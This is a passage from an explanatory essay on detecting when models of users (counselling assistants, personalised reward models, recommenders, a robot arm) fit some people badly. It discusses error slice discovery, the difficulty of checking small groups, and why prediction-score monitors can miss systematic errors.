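An out-of-distribution test on a chatbot's inputs would find some atypical users, such as people who write in a dialect that is rare in the data. It would miss the low-income student in the college example, whose income is hidden context. She types the same question as everyone else and gets a familiar kind of answer, so only her reactions could reveal that the model doesn't fit her.

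Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Know You Before You Speak*, built a health counselling assistant that estimates the user's state of mind. For example, someone who mentions having taken a new medicine for two weeks may be worried about side effects, pleased with their progress or thinking of stopping. The assistant predicts how the user will reply, then uses the difference between the predicted and actual replies to correct its model of them. It favours messages that should reduce its uncertainty about the user, as well as those that serve the goal of the conversation. The method improved results on counselling benchmarks.

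*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) also looks for informative questions by asking a new user to compare the two answers for which its prediction could be furthest off. It describes each user by weights on a shared set of reward functions. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) estimates how uncertain it is about each new user's preferences. But both measure uncertainty only about which combination of shared functions fits a person. If no combination fits, more comparisons may make the system increasingly confident in the least bad one, as with the robot arm that had only two goals to choose from.

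### Searching for badly served groups

Errors shared by many similar people are stronger evidence that a model doesn't fit than one person's errors, which may be due to chance. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines the task of finding such groups automatically. An error slice is a group whose average error exceeds the overall average by more than a set margin, and whose members are similar enough for a developer to see what they share. With an overall error of 10% and a margin of 5 percentage points, any coherent group with an error above 15% would count. The developer doesn't have to name the groups beforehand, so the method could in principle find specialists that a comparison of age groups would miss.

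*Divisi* (2025) describes an interactive tool for this kind of search. Its examples include groups with many dissatisfied people and groups for whom predicted star ratings were wrong by three stars or more. *CB-SLICE* (2026) compares search methods on data in which the groups that a model fails on are already known. One of its measures counts how many of the ten examples that a method ranks as most typical of a group really belong to it. A good score shows that a method can recover known failures, but it doesn't guarantee that the method will find one nobody suspected.

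Small groups remain hard to check. *RouteRec* (2026) tried to choose the best recommender for each of 500 users. Among 18 users it classes as "long-tail", the chosen recommenders succeeded for 37.0% on average over three runs, compared with 33.3% for a simple keyword-matching method. That difference is two-thirds of one person. The paper concludes that 500 labelled users were too few to establish whether choosing by subgroup works. A company with millions of users could assemble larger groups, but it would still need feedback from the people in them.

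### Wrong models that raise no alarm

All these checks look for a mismatch between what a model predicts and what people do, so they can't detect a wrong model that predicts correctly. Bobu and colleagues found such a case when they changed the starting position in the test where people kept the cup away from their bodies. Some of the movements also happened to avoid the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that the people making them wanted to protect it. If someone later moved the laptop, the arm might carry hot coffee right past these people. Demonstrations that avoided the body but not the laptop did produce low confidence, so people can expose the error by giving more varied demonstrations.

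*Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) shows that monitors based on a model's prediction scores can miss systematic errors when the feature that would expose them is unrelated to the predicted probabilities. Suppose a reward model gives every user a 50% chance of preferring a technical answer, when specialists always prefer it and beginners never do. Every choice then has a predicted probability of 0.5, so a specialist who picks 20 technical answers in a row gets the same score as someone who chooses at random. To find the error, the developer also has to look at the pattern of choices or compare users by expertise.

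Accurate predictions may even contribute to the harm. For the man who is trying to stop gambling, a recommender's model confidence would rise with every betting video he opened, because the model correctly predicts what he will do. Only another kind of evidence, such as a later survey, could show that the model doesn't fit what he wants.
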